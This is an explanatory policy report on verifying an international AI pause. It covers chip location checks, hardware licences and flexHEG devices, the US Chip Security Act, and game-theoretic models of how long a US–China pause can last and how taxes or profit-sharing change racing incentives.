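*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the independent research group FAR.AI, covers a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May. One obstacle to re-running is that AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same inputs, for example when they add numbers in a different order. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles these differences when a finished model answers questions. Other researchers described faster zero-knowledge proofs, which may make real-time proofs for the largest models plausible in the coming years. The participants considered it feasible with current methods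 to prove which model is running. They left proving how a developer trained a model to future research, although a pause on training would depend on such proof.

There are cost targets for the monitoring equipment but no reliable measurements of its cost. Cankaya thinks it should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If an H100 costs $30,000, those limits are $60 million and $6 million for the chips in the example. One sensor per chip would give the most precise readings but require millions of devices worldwide. One per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. Relying on features inside chips could be the most expensive choice if existing chips are insecure, since replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

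Estimates of how long verification will take to be ready also differ. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make, but the design is still a working draft. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development before they could be used. The researchers at the 2026 workshop were more optimistic about what is technically possible, but many of the approaches they discussed were not yet ready for use at scale. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that research now can make later agreements easier by reducing costs and security worries.

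If states agreed to pause training before these tools were ready, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. David (in Somerville) (1 December 2026), who is not an expert in the field, made this point in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, and it is consistent with what the specialists say about readiness. Inspectors can confirm a shutdown fairly easily, because idle chips draw little power and switched-off ones draw none. But a shutdown also stops the medical research, customer services and safety work that use the same chips. Working verification tools would let those activities resume while the ban on training continued.

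## Controls built into AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its housing that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Some mechanisms would only give other people information, such as proof of the chip's location or a signed record of its work. Others would restrict what the owner can do by requiring a renewable licence, keeping the chip from joining a large cluster or shutting it down.

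### Proving where a chip is

Because no signal travels faster than light, a location check can use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip could be. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels at most about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10 ms round trip, the signal can cover at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

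The true distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and routers and the chip add delay. A smuggler can add more delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't remove any. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Hong Kong could not answer a Singapore server over fibre in less than 26 ms. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that a chip answering in 10 ms could be up to 1,500 km away.

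Using several servers narrows down where a chip could be, but some borders are still hard to check. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server on Taiwan's coast would need a reply from the chip within 1.3 ms to rule out the mainland.

Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

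The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can load it onto a computer in Singapore and have it reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat this for each one. Disconnecting the chip is easier, and because a missing reply may mean the chip is broken, someone has to inspect it in person. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The US government addressed remote access separately in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026).

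### Records, licences and cluster limits

Nvidia's H100 chip already has some of the features it needs to sign a record of its work. Nvidia fuses secret keys into it at the factory, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in software) when it starts. It also counts its own operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

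For licences, Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that scatters about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the circuit generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it, and the circuit checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its piece of logic and the chip stops working properly.

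The circuits would use 400 million transistors at 40,000 each, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks each circuit would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from the chip's power use or disrupt the check with voltage pulses. A milder scheme from RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, so a smuggled cluster of 20,000 chips would do the work of 200.

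Cluster limits look less promising. Chips could enforce Scher and Thiergart's rule of fast connections within a group and slow ones outside it. One proposal sets the outside limit at 1 GB per second. An update for a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 GB and would take 20 seconds to send at that speed. INTELLECT-1, a model of that size trained across several continents, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so these transfers would have taken up less than 1% of its training time. A 400-billion-parameter model would need 13 minutes per exchange, which would be a significant burden but might not stop a determined developer.

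### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG that could perform any of these functions under rules that can change later. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

The device adds a small second computer, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip or group of chips. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can act as an interlock, which blocks an action until certain conditions are met. For example, it could encrypt a trained model before it leaves the device, so that only other approved devices can run it. It could also stop a training run that passes a compute threshold without permission.

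A sealed enclosure protects the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign valid statements. The circuit could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses and destroy the AI chip. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

To count the compute behind a model, each device attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on. Suppose three groups of devices contribute 4, 5 and 6 × 10^24 operations to one training run. The devices add these up to 1.5 × 10^25, but the final receipt can hide that total and show the verifier only that the model stayed under a cap of 5 × 10^25. To prove that it did not train a larger model, a developer can produce receipts showing that other work used its data centre's whole capacity.

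The guarantee processor can't detect what someone will do with a result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them.

Several states could control the rules jointly, with the processor accepting a change only if enough of them have signed it. If five states hold keys and a change needs four signatures, no state can impose a change alone, but any two can block it by refusing to sign. If a change needs all five signatures, any one state can block it.

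Blocking is a bigger problem if the devices also have to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, or stop working. If every state must sign each update, one state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of joint control and notes that no prototype exists. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device with an expired licence could fall back on simple rules, such as a maximum cluster size. Small users could then keep working during a dispute, while large training runs would stop.

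### Devices that verify and devices that enforce

The same hardware can be set up to verify compliance without enforcing it. The owner can then use the chips for anything, including breaking an agreement, but can't produce valid receipts that hide the violation. In the repeated game described earlier, this shortens the delay before others discover cheating. Enforcement instead lowers the payoff a state gets from racing alone, because the state can't use its existing chips for a forbidden run even if it is willing to get caught.

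Enforcement is therefore most useful against those whom punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorist groups or very powerful states. It also stops a government from leaving an agreement overnight. But a state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without the controls, so Petrie and colleagues want inspectors in the factories too. They think either version could be stable if states detected cheating quickly, but warn that governments may see binding rules as a violation of sovereignty.

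As an intermediate option, an owner can voluntarily lock its chips into a rule for a fixed period, and others can check that the lock is on. For example, two rival companies could each lock their chips against training runs above a certain size for six months. Each would know that the other could not cheat on those chips, and nobody would hold a permanent off-switch. They would still have to account for any chips without the locking device.

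### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, including some outside the chip, by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research.

| Function | What an H100 already has | What is missing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location from signal delay | A protected area that can sign replies | Software and landmark servers | Near-term |
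| Signed record of work | Keys, firmware checks and counters | Counters that resist tampering, and protection that covers many chips at once | Needs research |
| Renewable licence or off-switch | Keys and firmware checks | Circuits that resist a state with physical access | Needs research |
| Cluster limit inside the chip | Fast links within a group of chips | A secure limit on other links | Speculative |
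| Joint approval by several states | Nothing | The whole system | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would most need are mostly the least mature. On the estimates given earlier, if work on chips that count their own operations began at the end of 2026, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. By about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, or around 2036 in the optimistic one, chip making would be too dispersed for a few governments to impose such controls.

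Chips without the controls would remain in use during that time. If every new chip had the controls from some date on, and the world's raw computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would make up at most 15% of capacity after two years and 2% after four. But a small share can still be dangerous, because a hundred thousand H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, and better algorithms make each old chip more useful for training every year. Large cloud companies have typically written off servers over five or six years, but that is an accounting estimate, and the chips may work for longer.

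An agreement would therefore need to register the old chips and then monitor or retire them. Location software can run on chips already installed, and Petrie and colleagues suggest adding custom network cards, seals and cameras to existing servers. These additions would be less secure than a purpose-built device, but could be ready years sooner.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks, or something equivalent, for the AI chips it exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders then put it into the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released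 on 8 December requires businesses to track their chips. As of 9 December, the measures were not yet law, but Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the committee approved in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and periodic visits by auditors would count as a mechanism. Exporters would have to report evidence of tampering and any case where the mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. The department would also study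 stronger mechanisms for up to two years and could require them up to two years after that.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that importers can move chips ahead of periodic visits, so the visits should be random. The original bill also allowed only 180 days, rather than a year, for the first requirement. Both criticisms seem fair, though the department could act faster and choose surprise inspections.

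The bill provides for verification but not enforcement. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill instead forbade features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and left measures such as slowing down chips for a later study to consider.

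The Act covers only exports, so China would learn nothing from it about training inside the United States. It is a tool for keeping chips from a rival, but mutual restraint requires each side to see what the other does at home. The Act could still produce technology and experience that a treaty might use. Petrie and colleagues expected American export rules to create the first demand for such devices. But the rule they had in mind, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

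### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors (deliberate ways around a system's security) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that nobody should build in back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. A year later Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

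Nvidia has been more open to tracking than to remote control. In December 2025 it announced optional software that customers install to monitor their chips, including where they are, and said the software could not control them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s.

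Reber's security argument is strong against off-switches. An attacker who stole the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running, and one who blocked the licensing servers could stop honest owners' chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the protected areas inside Intel's ordinary processors. The argument is weaker against location software that only signs a reply, because a flaw in it might reveal where chips are or let a smuggler fake an answer, but wouldn't necessarily let anyone switch the chips off.

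Some attackers would have physical access to the chips. Ansari expects states to be able to open and alter individual chips, but not thousands of them. If a laboratory needed a day for each chip, ten laboratories would take almost three years to alter 10,000. A flaw planted at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip at once. Ansari doesn't expect any chip to be tamper-proof, and therefore wants tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear material.

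The chip industry also fears losing foreign buyers. Three companies that develop location technology told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. These companies would profit from the requirement, but their argument is plausible for a buyer in a country that the US government suspects of tolerating smuggling. The argument doesn't apply to an off-switch, which would make the buyer's hospitals and banks dependent on whoever issues the licences. That would give the buyer a good reason to prefer a Chinese chip, and each sale lost this way would weaken the concentration of supply that the controls depend on.

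The most serious objection is that these controls give too much power to whoever holds the keys. A government that controlled chip licences could switch off another country's AI, whereas international nuclear inspectors can't switch off a country's reactors. Joint control reduces this power only if the other states can inspect the design and the factories, because a hidden second key could bypass their signatures. Petrie and colleagues propose open designs and taking sample chips apart to compare them with the plans. Until states have done this, China and the United States have little reason to accept each other's off-switches. Devices that only verify are easier to accept, because a hostile key holder could falsify or leak records but would have no built-in way to stop the chips.

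## How long a mutual pause can last

During a mutual pause, discovering a rival's breakout helps only if there is still time to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates the length of this response window and finds that it can shrink even while both countries keep their promises.

### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. When the pause begins, the leader is at 0 and the follower is six months behind.

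Let F be the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The follower advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − F_B, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research. Its initial speed is a, and e^(γt) is the growth in the follower's research capacity as it acquires compute. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents how much AI helps research, and it rises tenfold as F_B goes from 0 to 1. The second term is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in Gan's calibration) and stops if the follower takes the lead.

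If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. Catching up therefore takes longer than the original lead. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up in

ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. For a follower that had been keeping pace, this is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the lead. With no diffusion, a six-month lead lasts six months. With u = 3.9, it lasts twelve.

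Gan used this relationship in reverse, calculating diffusion from the six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time estimated by the AI Futures Project. His figure of 81% for diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress therefore depends on two guesses. If the lead were eight months, the constant-speed formula would give a share of 58%.

### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips to serve customers, the capability gap stays the same, but a follower that breaks the pause later has more compute to catch up with. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. The follower's own research would start twice as fast after one year of the pause, and four times as fast after two. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months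 after two years.

Gan assigns payoffs to find out whether governments would still keep the agreement. A country values its survival at 1, plus 4 for sole control of advanced AI or 2 for shared control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Without monitoring, these values produce a prisoner's dilemma, which in the letters used earlier has T = 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, R = 2.5 for mutual restraint, P = 1.0 for a race and S = 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

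Monitoring finds evidence of a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the honest country finds out in time, it restarts development and both get P. If not, the cheat gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

(T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 = 32%.

The same fraction limited the detection delay in the repeated game. Here it means m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

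Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two limits are equal when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
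| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so both countries prefer the agreement until month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would be a greater burden than the agreement is worth to them.

The amounts of monitoring in the table are small. At the start of the pause, with m = 0.0319, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, and 68% of breakouts would succeed. That would deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it gives little protection against one that misjudges its chances. Raising the chance of timely detection to 95% would require m = 0.25 and cost 6.7, more than four times the gain from restraint.

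### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

| Change | Last month in which both countries prefer the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

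If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is 31.8 months because the planned pause lasts 36 months. A breakout that began after that limit would not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start.

In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, bringing the follower's safety research up to the leader's level cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff for restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The agreement still lasts longer if verifying the safety research raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

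More evenly matched rivals have less time for a pause. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and its research goes faster with more compute. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, so the agreement can't begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement begin, but it would last only about five months.

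This matters for the United States and China because Gan's follower is very weak on its own, with research as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which puts China at about 11% of the American level. By the square-root rule, China's own research would then be about a third as fast as America's. Gan's results for similar followers imply that an agreement would last between about three and eight months, rather than nineteen. This assumes that China uses its chips as productively as the United States does and concentrates them in one project.

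If the two countries are equally capable, either can take the lead as soon as it breaks out. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement can't begin. If it takes twelve months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months to the top of the scale, until month 22.8. Pausing at a lower level of capability would therefore leave more time to respond. *AI breakout time* proposes choosing the capability level for a pause by how long a skilled team would need to break out.

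### Why both countries might still race

Monitoring makes restraint worthwhile only for a country that expects its rival to hold back. If A expects B to break out but pauses anyway, it gets at best P if it discovers the breakout in time, and S if it doesn't. If A races from the start, it gets P for certain. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however closely the countries monitor each other.

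With the minimum monitoring in the table, cheating and restraint have equal payoffs, so even slight doubt that its rival will hold back makes racing the better choice for a country. But if m is 0.045 at the start instead of 0.0319, a country does better by holding back as long as it thinks there is at least a 52% chance that its rival will too. The extra monitoring also reduces the payoff from restraint to about 1.3, and a year later it is barely enough to deter cheating.

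Gan's agreement is self-enforcing but not self-stabilising. A country that breaks out can't stop again, and if its breakout is discovered, the countries race until the end of the game. Gan leaves out renegotiation and repeated renewals, which might make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which would make it harder.

### The danger of slowing down alone

Gan also simulates a leader that slows down while the follower keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about when the danger ends.

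| Leader's policy | Danger ends when the first country reaches 1 | Danger lasts until both reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Waiting period before new models assist research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

Without a rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the waiting period would lower it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where the follower can catch up while having very dangerous AI and weaker safety research. The follower's contribution to the overall risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the waiting period. The quota spreads the delay over the whole period, so it increases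 the follower's contribution less.

The harm appears only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from its rival, for example through a defensive intervention. In the last column, where the follower's danger continues, the ceiling makes almost no difference and the waiting period slightly reduces the risk. The policies in the table lower the risk by at most 13 percentage points in that case. A much slower pace, in which the leader uses 25% of its compute for safety and only 0.85% for capability research (roughly the least that keeps it ahead), lowers the risk further, to 67%, but shrinks its lead until it has no time left to respond to the follower. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe if the follower's danger continues, compared with 7% if the first country to finish ends it.

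The AI Futures Project wants slowdowns to come late, because more capable AI can then help with safety research. It would also relax the ceiling if China accelerated. In Gan's simulations, the leader keeps following the rule even as its rival catches up, which a government that could see this happening would be unlikely to do. The project also expects domestic pacing to slow China, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. Gan's equation includes this effect, but in his simulations it is too small to prevent the harm from a late slowdown.

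A ceiling fixes the monthly risk but lets the delay vary. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator that wants to guarantee both a ceiling and a latest date needs to know the least that safety research could achieve. If progress turns out to be slow, the regulator must either exceed the ceiling or miss the date, and a longer delay gives the follower more time.

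A leader can also gain time by making its advances harder to copy. In Gan's model, the follower's initial catch-up time is 12 months. Halving the rate at which the leader's advances spread to the follower lengthens it to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3.

### A simpler condition for agreements backed by hardware

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a treaty that relies on the devices that Petrie and colleagues proposed for checking or restricting AI chips. Their model has no clock and no monitoring costs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning a race is worth W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe,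 cheating is worth W(1 − p)q. The agreement is stable when this is less than 1, or

q < 1/[W(1 − p)].

Suppose states value winning at no more than 1.5 times the agreement (W ≤ 1.5) and see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in a race (p ≥ 10%). The agreement then holds if the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. The main text rounds this to 75% and misprints W as at least 1.5. The appendix correctly has at most 1.5, since a more valuable victory makes cheating more tempting. However, the appendix wrongly states that cheating is never worthwhile once p exceeds 1/W, which is 67% for W = 1.5. The condition above gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W, or 33%.

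The table shows the highest chance of winning at which the agreement holds.

| Value of winning (W) | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Any |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Any below 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 40% |

Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep a cheat's chance of winning near 50%. That is enough for the top two rows but not for the bottom one, where the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 60%. They set W at 1.5 as a compromise between states that care little about gains beyond what they have (W near 1) and states that value every extra resource equally (W between 2 and 10). The result depends heavily on W, which may well be above 1.5 for a government that describes AI as a race for global dominance.

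Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it probably is. If defeat is worth half as much as the agreement, the 74% limit falls to 61%.

The condition gives a reason to prefer devices that only verify. With these devices, if one side cheats, the other can use its chips without restriction as soon as it finds out. If the devices enforce rules, a state that secretly learns to bypass them gains a larger lead because its rival's chips stay restricted. Suppose a cheating state has a 60% chance of winning against a rival that can respond at once and an 80% chance against one that can't. With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, cheating is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, though its collapse could lead to a sudden race with unrestricted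 chips.

Under the same assumptions, a state that already has an 80% chance of winning would refuse to join. The follower could persuade it to join by offering concessions that make the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leader. Aarne and Petrie also think an agreement could be restored after a small violation, which isn't possible in Gan's game. The state that cheated could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, provided it hadn't gained too large an advantage.

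Gan's clock implies that q may rise during a pause, because a cheater can build the same lead in less time as compute grows. An agreement that meets Aarne and Petrie's condition when states sign it may therefore no longer meet it two years later.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Some of Gan's results follow from the structure of the model. The follower takes longer to catch a halted leader than the size of the lead suggests whenever part of its progress comes from diffusion. If the follower's compute grows without limit during a pause, its catch-up time falls towards zero, so the agreement must eventually fail unless monitoring gets cheaper or restraint becomes more valuable. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium as long as the payoffs keep the same ranking.

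The date of month 18.9 is much less certain. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control. He also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, compared with 80% in his simulation of the same rivalry. Under the simulation's risks, a country that discovered a breakout in the first six months would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Monitoring could not deter cheating then, because no one would believe the country's threat to restart. As safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, the agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

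If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain less by avoiding a race. They then prefer the agreement only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. So in this model an agreement can fail if the risk from a race is either too high or too low.

Gan also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower gains something lasting from its temporary lead, such as a military advantage. Economists at RAND have modeled when economic feedback makes such leads permanent.

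The leader might cheat too, and Gan assumes a fixed 12-month window for responding. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. The speed of AI progress has little effect on how long the agreement lasts. Doubling the time AI takes to progress from 0 to 1, from 18 months to 36, moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

### What a freeze on chips would change

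The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If neither country added chips, γ would be zero, and with Gan's other numbers the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it broke out. At his baseline monitoring cost, the agreement could then last for the whole planned pause. Slower growth would also help. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would limit growth to one doubling a year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, a follower that broke out after three years would still need more than seven months to catch up.

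A freeze would also make the end of a pause less dangerous. Without one, compute in Gan's model grows 64-fold in three years, and the leader can then get from 0 to 1 in 3.6 months instead of 18. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that such a build-up could cause a fast intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. This added danger matters little if a race would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, but it matters a lot if the original risk was 10%.

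Freezing chips would not be enough if training kept getting more efficient. The freeze would also deprive customers of new capacity and might slow safety research. Gan's model leaves out this possible slowdown because it assumes that safety progress depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount.

Some proposals would restrict factories more than chips. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains a draft treaty under which member states would normally approve chip sales to one another but control chip-making equipment more tightly. The reasoning is that chips last only a few years, while a country that built factories and then left the treaty could keep producing chips for much longer. Such a treaty would limit how fast a country could add chips after leaving, but the response window would still shrink if members kept adding chips while the treaty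 was in force.

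## Taxes, liability, profit-sharing and conditional pledges

Inspectors and chip controls mainly expose or block cheating, while other proposals change what a developer gains by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone.

Suppose a government charges every developer that races. If the charge is above 2, racing alone yields less than the 3 from both holding back, and racing against another racer yields less than the 0 from holding back. Each developer then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the charge is between 1 and 2, holding back is better only when the rival races, so one developer races and the other holds back.

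| Rule | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both race |
| Charge of 1.5 for racing | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | One races |
| Charge of 2.5 for racing | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | Both restrain |
| Lone racer gives half to the public | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | Both restrain or both race |
| Lone racer gives half to its rival | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Both restrain |

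A developer that expects to escape the charge half the time will ignore it unless the charge exceeds 4. The effect of sharing gains depends on who receives them. If the public does, a developer that expects its rival to race will still race, because holding back alone earns nothing. Giving the rival any share above 40% makes restraint the better choice in every case.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise, before anyone knows which of them will earn extremely large profits, to give away part of any such profits. The amount depends on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In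 the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion when world product is $268 trillion owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

The promise would cost little today because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected present cost of about $650 million, although the 10% discount rate they mention gives roughly $1 billion. They think American law would allow the promise, as it allows share options, because courts judge the cost of a commitment when a company makes it, not when the company pays.

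The windfall clause aims to cushion job losses and reduce inequality, and *Democratising AI* (2023) treats it as one of several ways to spread AI profits. The clause does much less to slow a race. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies always to gain from earning more, so a company would keep part of every extra dollar, and a prize of 5 would still be worth more to it than a prize of 3. The shared money also goes to the public, so a developer that holds back alone still gets 0.

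No frontier developer has publicly signed the clause. The closest real example was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. OpenAI set the cap in 2019, at 100 times the investment for its first backers, and dropped it when the company restructured in 2025. Such a promise gives rivals little assurance if the company can renegotiate it before the windfall arrives.

### Sharing the prize with rivals

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how much sharing it would take to stop two developers from deploying AGI too early. Let V be the value of an AGI that works, π the chance that it works, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss each side suffers if it fails. The loser of the race gets a share z of the value. The expected payoffs are

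first to deploy: (1 − z)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: zπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. Each wants to deploy first once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2z)π], however large D is. Someone who counted both sides' losses would wait until V reached [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. If π is 80%, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner keeps everything (z = 0), the developers deploy when V reaches 12.5 instead of 62.5. Giving the loser 40% (z = 0.4) raises their threshold to 62.5.

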